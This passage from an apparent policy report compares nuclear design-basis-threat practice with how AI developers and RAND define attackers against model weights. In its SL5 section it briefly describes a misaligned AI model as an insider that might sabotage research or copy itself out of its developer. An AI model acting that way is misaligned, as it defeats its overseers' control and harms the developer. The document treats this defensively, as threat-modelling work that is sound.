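The NRC instead covers insiders mainly by inspecting how plants vet their staff, control access and test for drugs and alcohol. In 2026 it decided to merge those inspections into broader ones. It also inspects computer security separately, and those inspections produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. The agency expects that number to fall as the plants' programmes mature, and will now inspect computer security every three years instead of every two. Its staff conceded that, as plants install more digital equipment, the change could delay the discovery of problems that plants miss.

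### Simulated attacks

Do, Meece and colleagues (2026) argue in *iFAN Ecosystem* that the analysis behind physical protection relies too heavily on static models, fixed rules and field tests under tight constraints, which can't capture how complex and changeable modern nuclear facilities are. The three-layer example is static in this sense because its attackers follow one path at a set speed, and would keep to it even if they saw guards coming.

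The group, based at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is building a three-dimensional virtual power plant with fences, vehicle barriers and guard towers. It intends to simulate intrusions, including some with robots and drones, and to calculate the routes that attackers and defenders might take and how long barriers would hold. An operator could use the results to change patrols or move a barrier. Computers could simulate thousands of attacks without needing guards to take part. Varying the response time and the attackers' path each time would give a range of results instead of the single 0.68 in the example.

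The virtual plant also connects to a network of real and simulated control equipment. In one demonstration, the researchers fed a false reading of 200°C into a cooling-water sensor that normally showed about 15°C, and the false value appeared in the virtual plant. This approach might eventually help planners study attacks that combine intruders with false alarm signals, though the demonstration involved no intruders.

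The intrusion simulation is still under development, and Do and colleagues report no results from it. It will need reliable data on how long barriers last and how people behave under attack, or it will repeat the old assumptions in more detail. Force-on-force exercises are one of the few sources of such data, so developers will depend increasingly on exercises the plants run themselves.

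## How is the threat revised, and has revision kept up?

A site can become less secure even when its sensors, barriers and guards stay the same. In the invented example, better cutting tools lowered the site's effectiveness from 0.68 to 0.40. The operator doesn't have to respond until officials notice the new tools and add them to the design basis threat. The IAEA's 2021 guide describes how a State should keep its threat statements current, and the American rule shows how long this can take in practice.

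### Review and revision

A review checks whether the threat assessment and threat statements still describe the credible attackers, and a revision changes those documents. The IAEA gives 12 to 18 months as an example of the interval between reviews, and wants officials to repeat the process they used for the original assessment. They should also consider new capabilities with no known link to nuclear sites. For instance, if bank robbers began using a faster saw, reviewers would ask whether it could cut through the door of a nuclear store.

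A review may end with no change. If it finds that the assessment misses a credible threat, the agencies revise the assessment together. They then revise the design basis threat if the changes in the assessment are "substantial and fundamental". This threshold spares operators from rebuilding their defences after every small change, but small changes can add up. Suppose the militants in the invented country gain one member a year, growing from seven to eleven in four years. Officials who compare each assessment with the previous one will find one extra person every time and may never call the change fundamental. Comparing the latest assessment with the one behind the current design basis threat is safer because it would show all four additions, but the IAEA does not specify which comparison to make.

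Changes in policy and lessons about defences can also lead officials to review a threat statement. If a mock attack succeeds with a tactic that nobody had listed, they may need to reconsider their assumptions about attackers as well as how the site is guarded.

### Between reviews

The IAEA lists four kinds of event that may justify a review before the next one is due:

- an event in any country, nuclear or not, that significantly changes the threat or how people perceive it
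- a change in policy, law or international arrangements that affects who is responsible for what
- a change at a facility that alters the possible consequences of an attack, such as the use of more highly enriched material
- a proposal from an agency, a technical support organisation or an operator.

The third kind can also justify a weaker threat, for example when a research reactor returns its highly enriched uranium to the supplier and so has less for a thief to steal.

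Even an early review takes time, so the IAEA asks regulators and other agencies to set up a way of passing threat information quickly to each other and to operators. Operators who hear informally about a new capability should in turn tell the regulator, and the authorities then judge whether the report is credible and how urgently to act.

The IAEA also suggests that States define elevated threat levels in advance, each with extra measures that operators will take when the level rises. Suppose the police in the invented country find the better cutting tools in a thief's van. The agency raises the threat level, and the operator moves its standby guards closer to the store, as agreed. The guards now arrive in three and a half minutes instead of five, which brings the site's effectiveness back to 0.68 within a day. Nobody has to design or negotiate anything during the emergency. But guards cannot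 work overtime for years, so the operator will eventually need a stronger wall, and the agency will need to revise the design basis threat to require one.

### How the American wording changed

The NRC adopted its design basis threats in 1979 and has reviewed the threat regularly since. It has substantially changed the public wording of the sabotage version only twice, in 1994 and 2007. Between those changes, it strengthened the threat through orders whose details are secret.

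| Clause | 1979 | 1994 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | "Several persons", well trained and dedicated | No change | No stated number; four modes of attack; "willing to kill or be killed"; able to identify targets |
| Inside help | May include one knowledgeable person | No change | No stated number |
| Weapons | "Up to and including" hand-held automatic weapons | No change | "Including" hand-held automatic weapons |
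| Transport | Not mentioned | A four-wheel-drive land vehicle | Land and water vehicles |
| Vehicle bomb | Not mentioned | A four-wheel-drive land vehicle | Land or water, possibly alongside an assault |
| Computers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "A cyber attack" |

The 1979 version followed 1970s research into comparable crimes and was not prompted by any single attack. The 1994 change followed the truck bombing of the World Trade Center in February 1993 and an intrusion the same month at a nuclear plant, where a man drove a car through the gate. The new clauses covered these kinds of attack, but read literally, they left out any vehicle without four-wheel drive.

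The theft version was broader in some respects. Before 2007 it already gave the attackers "the ability to operate as two or more teams" and included a conspiracy among employees. The NRC had therefore considered attacks by several teams before September 2001, but had not included them in the sabotage threat that power plants had to defend against.

After September 11, the NRC imposed new security requirements through orders, which take effect without a public rulemaking. In February 2002 it ordered power plants to prepare for the loss of large areas to fire or explosion, and to address weaknesses in their computers. In October 2002 it ordered spent-fuel storage sites to protect against land vehicles and vehicle bombs, which the regulation did not require them to do. The orders of April 29, 2003 changed the design basis threat itself. According to the GAO, they raised the number of attackers,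 expanded the list of weapons and increased the size of the vehicle bomb. Plants had to add guards, patrols and barriers, check vehicles farther from the buildings, and screen their staff more thoroughly.

The 2007 rule turned the general features of these orders into a regulation that also bound future licensees. The NRC said that existing licensees would not have to change their approved security plans. The rule therefore updated the public description, but protection at existing plants had already changed.

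### What Congress asked for

The Energy Policy Act, signed on August 8, 2005, ordered the NRC to revise its design basis threats and to consider twelve factors. The Congressional Research Service (2008) reported that the nature of the design basis threat had been a fundamental concern of the NRC's critics. The twelve factors appear to cover what those critics feared the old version left out.

| Factor in the 2005 Act | What the NRC did in 2007 |
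|---|---|
| 1. The events of September 11 | Added several modes of attack and the willingness to die |
| 2. Physical, cyber, biochemical and other terrorist threats | Added cyber attack; kept the existing clause on incapacitating agents |
| 3. Several coordinated teams with many members | Added attacks by multiple groups; kept the number secret |
| 4. Help from several employees | Removed the reference to a single insider |
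| 5. Suicide attacks | Added "willing to kill or be killed" |
| 6. Attacks by water and air | Added water vehicles and bombs; left out aircraft |
| 7. Large explosives and modern weapons | Removed the upper limit on weapons and the four-wheel-drive limit on vehicle bombs; kept sizes secret |
| 8. Attackers with sophisticated knowledge of the plant | Added enough knowledge to find the right equipment |
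| 9. Long-lasting fires | No new wording; treated fire as a result of an attack |
| 10. Attacks on spent-fuel shipments | No new wording; relied on a separate order and planned a separate rule |
| 11. Emergency planning | No new wording; handled in separate programmes |
| 12. Theft or diversion of material | Kept the separate theft version and added the word "diversion" to the rule's purpose |

Eight of the twelve factors led to new wording about the attackers. One of the eight, attackers' willingness to die, changed little because the NRC said it had assumed this since its first design basis threats. The Act required the agency only to "consider" the factors, so it could lawfully leave out aircraft.

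Public comment had little effect on the final rule. Most comments concerned barriers against aircraft, which the NRC rejected. The only change it listed as a result of public comment was the addition of cyber attack. The NRC also tightened its 2005 proposal that attackers be able to operate "as one or more teams", which a plant might have read as a choice of which to defend against. The final rule made clear that a plan able to defeat only one mode of attack would not be enough.

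### How long each change took

The table below shows how long the NRC took after each event to publish a rule or issue an order in response.

| Event | Binding requirement | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| World Trade Center bombing, February 26, 1993 | Vehicle-bomb rule, August 1, 1994 | 17 months |
| September 11, 2001 | Order on loss of large areas and on computers, February 25, 2002 | 5.5 months |
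| September 11, 2001 | Orders on the design basis threat, April 29, 2003 | 19.5 months |
| September 11, 2001 | Final rule, March 19, 2007 | 66 months |
| Energy Policy Act, August 8, 2005 | Final rule, March 19, 2007 | 19 months |

The 2007 rule met its deadline. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the Act allowed 18 months for the rulemaking, which made the final rule due in May 2007. However, Congress had waited almost four years after September 11 to set that deadline.

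These times depend on which event they are counted from. The vehicle-bomb rule took almost 11 years, counting from the October 1983 truck bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut. The IAEA's list of triggers did not exist then, but it covers events in other countries and attacks on non-nuclear targets, so Beirut would be the proper starting point under today's guidance.

Sites also need time to improve their protection after a requirement becomes binding. After the 2003 orders, plants had to write new plans and the NRC had to review them. The NRC reported in November 2005 that it had approved them all.

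For almost four years between the orders and the rule, the published regulation still described "several persons" with a four-wheel-drive vehicle, while plants were preparing for a stronger attacker described in secret documents. Orders were the right choice for speed, since the full rule took more than three times as long, but the public could not comment on the change until the NRC had already made it.

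The record suggests that the time a revision takes matters more than the interval between reviews. If events occurred at random and nobody called an early review, the average wait from an event to the next review would be nine months under an 18-month cycle and six months under a 12-month cycle. Shortening the cycle would therefore save three months, while halving the 19.5 months that the NRC took to issue its orders would save almost ten. An early review removes the wait but doesn't shorten the drafting, and attackers who use AI may change in less time than either takes.

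### The audit of 2006

The GAO's audit explains part of what happened during those 19.5 months. It covered how the NRC set the 2003 threat, how the plants responded, and the force-on-force inspections. The United States then had 103 operating reactors at 65 sites in 31 states, according to the GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee (Wells 2006, *Nuclear Power*). The auditors compared the NRC threat staff's recommendations with the version the commissioners approved, and read the commissioners' written votes.

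The Government Accountability Office found the NRC's process for revising the design basis threat generally logical, because trained staff had based their recommendations on the demonstrated capabilities of terrorists. The problem arose when the staff sent draft recommendations to outsiders, including the nuclear industry. The staff changed some recommendations after the industry objected to some of the proposed weapons, among other things. NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence.

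The GAO concluded only that the consultation looked like industry influence, not that the influence was real. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, calling the report "shocking" and saying it detailed "inappropriate influence". The published evidence supports the GAO's more cautious wording. The staff dropped items after the industry objected to them, which is consistent with influence, but new intelligence could have led to the same result. Nobody without access to that intelligence can tell which explanation is correct.

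The GAO recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments, so that the people assessing attackers would not also hear what it would cost to stop them. This division of labour is sensible and follows the IAEA's order of tasks. The agency would have lost little, because operators could still have told the other office what the agency needed to know about their sites.

A year later, in its explanation of the 2007 rule, the NRC repeated its officials' objection to explicit criteria for the commissioners' decisions. It wrote that detailed criteria would be "unduly restrictive" and that the commissioners' judgement drew on 30 years of experience in regulating nuclear security.

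### More frequent revisions at the Department of Energy

The Department of Energy can change its design basis threat by internal order, and it did so more often. It issued a new one in May 2003, a stronger one in October 2004 and another in November 2005. In August 2008 it replaced the 2005 version with a policy called graded security protection. The gaps between the three design basis threats, 17 and 13 months, match the pace the IAEA later suggested for reviews.

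Revising at that pace is expensive, because the threat can change before a new guardhouse is finished. At the hypothetical site, each additional attacker requires ten more staff. At $100,000 a year per employee, that adds $1 million a year.

Suppose the agency raises the number of attackers from eight to ten, then lowers it to nine a year later. The operator first has to hire and train 20 people and start building a second guardhouse, because the existing one holds only 16 guards on duty. After the second revision, it has ten people too many and a larger building than it needs. A single revision from eight to nine would have required half as many new staff. The department's contractors faced this kind of problem at real sites, and taxpayers paid for it, whereas the NRC's licensees pay for their own guards.

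Frequent revision still has a safety advantage, since a site that is always rebuilding is at least building defenses against a recent assessment of the attacker. A State could get much of this benefit more cheaply by reviewing the threat often, using elevated threat levels to respond to sudden changes, and saving expensive construction for changes that have lasted through two or three reviews.

### How cyber attack entered the rules

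American plants had to address cyber attack before it appeared in the design basis threat. The February 2002 order told licensees to address weaknesses in their computers, and the April 2003 orders included language on the cyber threat. The industry and the NRC then produced a method for plants to assess themselves. However, the text of the new rule the NRC proposed in 2005 did not mention computers, and the agency later described the capability for cyber attack as "implied".

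The NRC added the words "A cyber attack" in 2007 for several reasons. Congress had listed cyber threats among its twelve factors. A February 2003 national strategy had suggested that such attacks would probably become more frequent and more capable. One commenter asked for independent experts to assess the full range of plant computers, and for procedures to detect and recover from an attack. The NRC agreed to name the threat but left the protective measures to a separate rule, which it completed in 2009.

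This is the one addition for which the NRC cited a forecast as well as past attacks. It shows that a regulator can act early when the change adds little burden. Plants had already started their computer security programmes, so the agency could say that the new clause added none.

In an explanation that is not part of the rule, the NRC said the clause means that the attacker can exploit weaknesses in a site's computers and communications to alter or destroy data and code, block access, and stop the equipment that the computers control. This covers sabotage well but doesn't mention copying secret files, which could help an attacker plan a raid.

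Such a short clause will not become outdated, because an attack with any new hacking tool is still a cyber attack. A precise public description can be too narrow from the start, as the 1994 clause on four-wheel-drive vehicles was. But when the public text covers everything, all later revision happens in the protected documents. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how long the NRC took to respond to any computer attack since 2007, although they can for the 1993 bombing.

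The IAEA moved more slowly. Its first guide on design basis threats appeared in 2009. The next year, researchers discovered Stuxnet, malware that had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. The IAEA published its revision in 2021, citing better coverage of cyber attacks as one of three reasons for broadening the guide. The revision added the model table's six cyber rows and lists new computer capabilities among the developments that may need immediate action. Twelve years is a long gap for a guide that suggests reviewing the threat every 12 to 18 months. Governments could still add cyber attributes at any time, because the IAEA's guidance doesn't bind them.

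### Where the American rules stand in late 2026

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. Section 5(g) directs the agency to change its reactor security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The IAEA accepts a change in policy as a reason to review a threat statement, so a review that begins with a presidential order is not irregular. But this order specified in advance that burdens should fall, whereas a threat review may find that they should rise.

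The main result so far is the security rule that the NRC proposed in June 2026. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in the announcement that the existing rules had "reflected the threats and technologies of the past". If he is right, the proposal addresses only part of the problem, because it would replace many fixed security measures with performance-based requirements but leave the wording of the design basis threat as it was in 2007.

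Critics agree with Nieh that the rules have fallen behind, but disagree about the direction in which they should change. Lyman argues that the NRC's requirements lagged behind the threat before September 2001, that the agency then raised its standards, and that it is now returning to its old habits. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the proposal's clear objective is to save reactor owners money. Almost all of the estimated savings would go to the industry, and less than 1% to the NRC. That doesn't prove security would suffer, because some rules may cost more than they are worth.

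The proposed changes to drug and alcohol testing, which is part of a plant's protection against insiders, are an example of revision that uses evidence well. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission examined about 35 years of results and found that contractors tested positive two to three times as often as licensees' own employees. It proposes to cut the random testing rate for most licensee employees from 50% to 25% a year, but keep it at 50% for guards, reactor operators and others in critical jobs. It would also let plants test saliva more widely. Staff watch people give saliva samples, which makes cheating harder, and attempts to cheat account for 25% to 30% of testing violations each year.

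Other proposals, such as the lighter rules for spent fuel stores, have less public data behind them. The NRC tightened protection of those stores in 2002, confirmed the change in 2007, and now proposes to relax it for many of them.

Several smaller changes came in the same year:

- In February the NRC abandoned three security rulemakings, partly because of the executive order. Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026) reports that one of them, on security at a deep repository for nuclear waste, dated from December 2007. After 18 years, the NRC had neither adopted nor rejected it.
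- In March it completed Part 53, a new licensing framework for advanced reactors, which includes "graded security requirements", according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*.
- In April it proposed to ease the security rules for the more dangerous radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals and industry. The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) describes the agency as mindful of the current threat environment.
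- In June it issued draft guidance on computer security at power reactors, listed in the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026).

Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) says the NRC is issuing rules and proposals so fast that they are hard to keep track of. The NRC initially gave the public 31 days to comment on the main security proposal, which runs to about 250 pages, and extended the period in July. In 2005 and 2006, the public had 107 days to comment on a rule that mostly repeated existing orders.

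The proposal is not yet law. Hale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, reported on October 28 that the NRC had just completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order. That rule lets applicants use test data from government reactor programmes and does not concern security. If the NRC completes the security rule in January 2027, as planned, the public process will have taken less than 20 months from the executive order, about as long as the agency took after September 11 to issue orders in secret. Public rulemaking is therefore not always what makes a revision slow.

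The NRC's commissioners approved the overhaul of force-on-force exercises in April 2026, and it needed no new regulation. The NRC is handing over to the plants the tests that might reveal a gap in the design basis threat, while the rule's description of the attackers is more than 19 years old. It still doesn't mention drones, which have since become cheap and common in war. That change alone would justify a review under the IAEA's triggers. The NRC may have carried one out and updated its protected documents, but the public rule wouldn't show it.

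## How do AI developers describe the attackers they defend model weights against?

No regulator gives AI developers a design basis threat, so each company decides which attackers its model weights must be protected from. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to a scale of attackers that the research organisation RAND published in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

That report deals only with the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. A thief who has the weights avoids the cost of training the model, which was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. RAND put the cost of running the model afterwards at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

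### Five grades of attacker

RAND calls its grades operational capacities, or OCs. Each describes the most that an operation of that grade could bring to bear.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Expertise | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | Limited professional knowledge of information security | None |
| OC2 | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | Broadly capable in information security | Own hacking infrastructure |
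| OC3 | 10 | Several months | $1 million | Experienced security professionals | Major hacking infrastructure |
| OC4 | 100 | One year | $10 million | Hacking, human intelligence, physical operations | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5 | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | Years ahead of the public state of the art | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The grades apply to single operations. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

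The budgets cover only the operation. At OC4, $10 million for 100 people working for a year is $100,000 each, which would leave little after salaries. The attackers can manage on this because their state has already paid for the tools and infrastructure. For the same reason, RAND warns against judging a state's abilities by what an attack would cost someone starting from nothing.

Each grade also has a title and some example actors. OC3, for instance, is titled "Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats". The scale therefore mixes actor categories with attributes, but RAND treats the titles only as examples and follows the definition when the two conflict.

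OC3 is harder to interpret because it covers both the team of ten outsiders and a quite different attacker, an insider such as a senior researcher, who has far less money and expertise but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, though it acknowledges that the measures overlap only in part. A company could spend that sum on keeping hackers out and remain exposed to the insider. The IAEA's model table would put the two in separate columns.

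### From attackers to security levels

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each as the protection needed against one of the five grades of attacker. To work out what each level requires, its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 methods that could help someone steal weights, including bribery, malicious code in a supplier's software, signals leaking from equipment and armed break-ins.

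The experts then scored how feasible each method was for each attacker category, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed the victim was an average technology company with ordinary security. A protective measure generally belongs in the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 on the method it counters. For example, if a method scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, the countermeasure would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible below OC4. RAND adjusted the resulting lists after further consultation, so the levels do not always match the scores.

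Each score reflects the actor in the grade who is best at that method. In OC3, the score for misusing access might be based on the insider, the score for armed break-in on a terrorist group, and the score for hacking on a criminal gang. Together, the scores describe a composite adversary of the kind the IAEA advises against. This does little harm in a checklist, where each measure counters one method. It would matter in an exercise, because the testers would be allowed to use a combination of abilities that no real group would have.

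A score also describes the chance that a single operation succeeds. If each operation has a 5% chance of obtaining the weights, a state that makes 20 independent attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). A company cannot tell how many attempts to expect, because RAND's figure of 100 a year covers all of a state's targets.

The scores are least certain for the strongest attackers, OC4 and OC5. The experts largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 but differed much more about these two. RAND suspects its assessments may be too low, because national security experts said most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

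*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted RAND's definitions unchanged when it applied the method to research ideas and techniques, which can leak through conversations as well as computers. The team sizes and budgets therefore do not account for attackers who use AI agents to do part of the work. Experts consulted for the report also judged that even OC1 attackers could exploit compromised software suppliers, former employees and exposed passwords, so a developer cannot assume that only states will reach it through its supply chain.

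### The strongest attacker

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a company would need to withstand the top grade of attacker. Its description of that attacker, taken almost word for word from OC5, is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion and state infrastructure.

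They also describe the attacker's goals, targets, motives and methods, which RAND's definition leaves open. The attacker may want to steal a model, tamper with it or make it unavailable. Its targets include weights, research, software, and the data going into and out of models. Its motive is to obtain AI that can automate AI research, or to stop a rival from having it. It may use insiders, compromised suppliers, physical intrusion, network hacking and inputs designed to subvert the AI system.

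The authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, which works within the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, according to the group's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Staff from AI companies and data-centre operators took part in its work, as did government specialists. The document's acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement.

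The standard has no legal force. Version 0.1, published in March 2026, is marked as a preliminary draft. It mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised chips, because the task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

Thiergart and colleagues class a misaligned AI model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as a form of insider threat. Such a model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. This version of their work contains no measures specific to that threat, but they expect many of the defences against states to help.

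The SL5 draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough for this attacker. It proposes five tiers of checks and lists government involvement as an open question. In nuclear security, defending against an attacker of this size would be mainly the State's responsibility. The draft asks the company to plan for that attacker before anyone has settled what the government would do.

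### A taxonomy built for a different risk

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) comes closer to the IAEA's method because its profiles consist entirely of attributes. The paper, a master's project at Tsinghua University, concerns open-weight models, which nobody needs to steal because anyone can download the weights. Zhang wants developers to specify, before testing a model, what sort of person might misuse it to build weapons or attack computers.

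The taxonomy has six attributes, each divided into tiers:

| Attribute | What it measures | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Ability to use and modify AI models | Prompts an existing interface | Redefines what is possible |
| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in the harmful field without AI | None relevant | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | Structure of the group | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more |
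| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and facilities already available | Public resources | Large, sustained facilities |
| Financial capacity | Money available for the objective | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Duration, including preparation | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Infrastructure has four tiers and the other five attributes have five each, which allows 12,500 possible profiles. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate with access to a university laboratory, months to spare and little money. For that profile, Zhang would test whether a model helps with planning, since the graduate already has much of the knowledge.

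Zhang drew the attributes from RAND's operational capacities, another RAND report on biological weapons, an analysis of how to deter the use of weapons of mass destruction, and a widely used model of the stages of a cyberattack. Zhang used other evidence to help set the tiers. For example, the boundaries for money rest largely on a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The time tiers draw on 272 American terrorism cases and a report on how long hackers stayed undetected in computer networks. Zhang acknowledges that these sources measure different things, since the terrorism cases cover preparation and the hacking report covers the intrusion itself.

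Zhang's matrix would separate the two attackers that RAND combines in OC3. It would classify the ten outsiders as a group with moderate funds and their own infrastructure, and the disgruntled researcher as a single person with privileged access and perhaps hardly any money. At the top of the scale, however, the matrix is too coarse for weight security. It places a state operation with $11 million in the same financial tier as one with $1 billion, although RAND's budgets for OC4 and OC5 differ by a factor of a hundred.

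The matrix also leaves out motive because Zhang wants profiles that do not depend on identity. It has no attribute for insider help, since an insider does not need to steal weights that the developer has published.

### Whom the companies mean to stop

Zhang also collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve AI developers' safety policies as of April 21, 2026. Most concern people who would misuse a model rather than steal it. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia gave no description at all. Others wrote "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining the terms. Magic, an AI coding company, was unusually precise, describing someone with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing.

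Anthropic's policy gives the most detail about weight theft. Until early 2026, it organised its protections into numbered AI Safety Levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a security standard for the third level, ASL-3, that was meant to stop criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, most employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard excluded a small number of non-state groups with state-level resources, and state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. Anthropic's reason was that testing should confirm that the model would add little to what these attackers could already do.

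Version 2.2, in effect from May 14, 2025, also widened the exclusion for insiders from only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic (2026) describes the change as minor. It may not be if "sophisticated" covers the senior researcher whom RAND uses as its example of an insider in OC3, because the ASL-3 standard would then not cover all of OC3. Outsiders can at least see what changed and when, which they cannot do for the NRC's protected documents.

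The newer Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Its recommendations go further as models become more capable:

- If a model can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, developers should guard against opportunistic theft. The attackers of concern are individuals and fairly small teams.
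- If a model can replace the scarce experts needed to create new weapons of this kind, developers should be able to resist well-resourced and well-staffed thieves. Anthropic expects this to require security roughly in line with RAND's SL4.
- If a model can automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, the thieves of concern include teams backed by the most capable states. Anthropic again suggests roughly SL4. Developers should also prevent malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, from using the models to cause a catastrophe.

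Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations unilaterally, arguing that the overall risk also depends on what its competitors do. Its own plan at the automation threshold includes doing ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers and keeping central records of all critical AI development, which it would search for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems.

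Anthropic's recommendation of "roughly" SL4 for automated research is hard to reconcile with RAND's scale. SL4 matches OC4, the standard operations of leading states. A model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation, which is OC5, and Thiergart and colleagues chose SL5 for this case. "Roughly" leaves room for more than SL4, and Anthropic says requirements should depend on the strongest plausible attackers. But a company planning new buildings would still need to know which level to design for.

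Anthropic also says that if an industry-wide safety regime existed, companies would not need to treat a rival credibly bound by it as a threat to their weights. Like section 50.13 of the American reactor rules, this exclusion depends on who the attacker is. One practical weakness is that a government could leave such a regime much faster than a company could strengthen its security.

Google DeepMind gives a different reason for excluding attackers. In its September 2025 framework, which Zhang quotes, it argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons have low to medium resources, so they are unlikely to be able to steal weights as well as an OC3 group could. This argument supports protection below SL3 for that risk.

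Excluding a gang because it could not use stolen weights itself assumes that the thief and the user are the same. A capable gang could sell the weights or publish them online, where a weaker group could download them. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The IAEA's screening method would keep the gang on the list, just as the invented agency kept thieves who might find a buyer for nuclear material. The same objection applies to Anthropic's ASL-3 exclusions wherever they depend on what the thieves themselves could do with a model.

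Zhang quotes phrases from OpenAI's April 2025 framework such as "novice" actors, terrorists and professional hackers. Zhang was looking for descriptions of people who might misuse models to make weapons or attack computers, so the survey does not show whom OpenAI's weight security is meant to stop. An outsider cannot tell from the labels either, because they don't include team size, budget or level of access.

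### European and Californian rules

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) asks developers of the most capable models to define a "security goal" that names the attackers their security is intended to stop, in order to limit the risks from unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who are not states, and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do now or may soon do. States are therefore included only if the developer expects them.

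California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unpublished weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". That phrase covers everyone from a careless contractor to a foreign intelligence service, so it sets no level of protection. Zhang observes that governments have so far mostly required openness from developers rather than particular technical measures.

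Both texts require a company to explain its choices, and the EU code also requires it to choose which attacker to defend against. Neither sets the values that a nuclear regulator would set for that attacker, so two companies could comply while preparing for very different thieves. Nuclear regulators had the same problem with a duty to provide "adequate" security.

### The descriptions against the IAEA's attributes

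None of these descriptions includes the number of insiders. That number matters because companies rely on two-person rules. Anthropic planned to require approval from more than one person for access to weights under ASL-3, and Thiergart and colleagues require two people for critical operations on protected models. Two cooperating insiders could defeat either rule, and the NRC's old study of insider thefts found that insiders sometimes worked together.

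Outsiders' knowledge of the target is nearly as neglected. A team that already knows which employees can approve access and which supplier maintains the servers saves much of the time that RAND allows it. The IAEA asks for a description of this knowledge separate from technical skill, whereas RAND and Thiergart et al. describe only the skill. A company that ran a mock theft would therefore have to decide how much to tell the testers.

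In the table, "specified" means the document gives a value or a description concrete enough to guide a test. "Implied" means the attribute can only be inferred from a label, a listed method or a reference to RAND's levels. The RAND column includes RAND's scored attack methods, and the Anthropic column refers to version 3.4.

| IAEA attribute | RAND | Thiergart and colleagues | Zhang | Anthropic | EU security goal | SB 53 |
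|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Specified | Specified | Implied | Specified | Specified | Specified |
| Motivation | Implied | Specified | Missing | Implied | Missing | Missing |
| Group size | Specified | Specified | Specified | Implied | Missing | Missing |
| Funding | Specified | Specified | Specified | Implied | Missing | Missing |
| Time and persistence | Specified | Specified | Specified | Implied | Missing | Missing |
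| Technical skill | Specified | Specified | Specified | Implied | Missing | Missing |
| Tools and infrastructure | Specified | Specified | Specified | Implied | Missing | Missing |
| Tactics | Specified | Implied | Missing | Implied | Missing | Missing |
| Weapons and violence | Implied | Implied | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Inside help | Specified | Implied | Implied | Specified | Implied | Implied |
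| Number of insiders | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Outsiders' knowledge of the target | Missing | Missing | Implied | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Supply-chain reach | Specified | Implied | Missing | Implied | Missing | Missing |

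## Which parts of the nuclear method carry over to model weights, and which must change?

Much of the nuclear method concerns how officials describe an attacker, and that part would work for model weights with little change. The rest depends on a thief having to carry the nuclear material away. Several of its assumptions fail for weights because a thief can copy them without physically removing anything.

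### What carries over

Describing the threat with specific values is the most useful practice to borrow. Suppose the invented country's new AI security agency requires a company to protect its model weights against two cooperating insiders. A rule that two people must approve any access would not be enough. The company would need a third approver, or an automatic limit that two employees working together cannot change.

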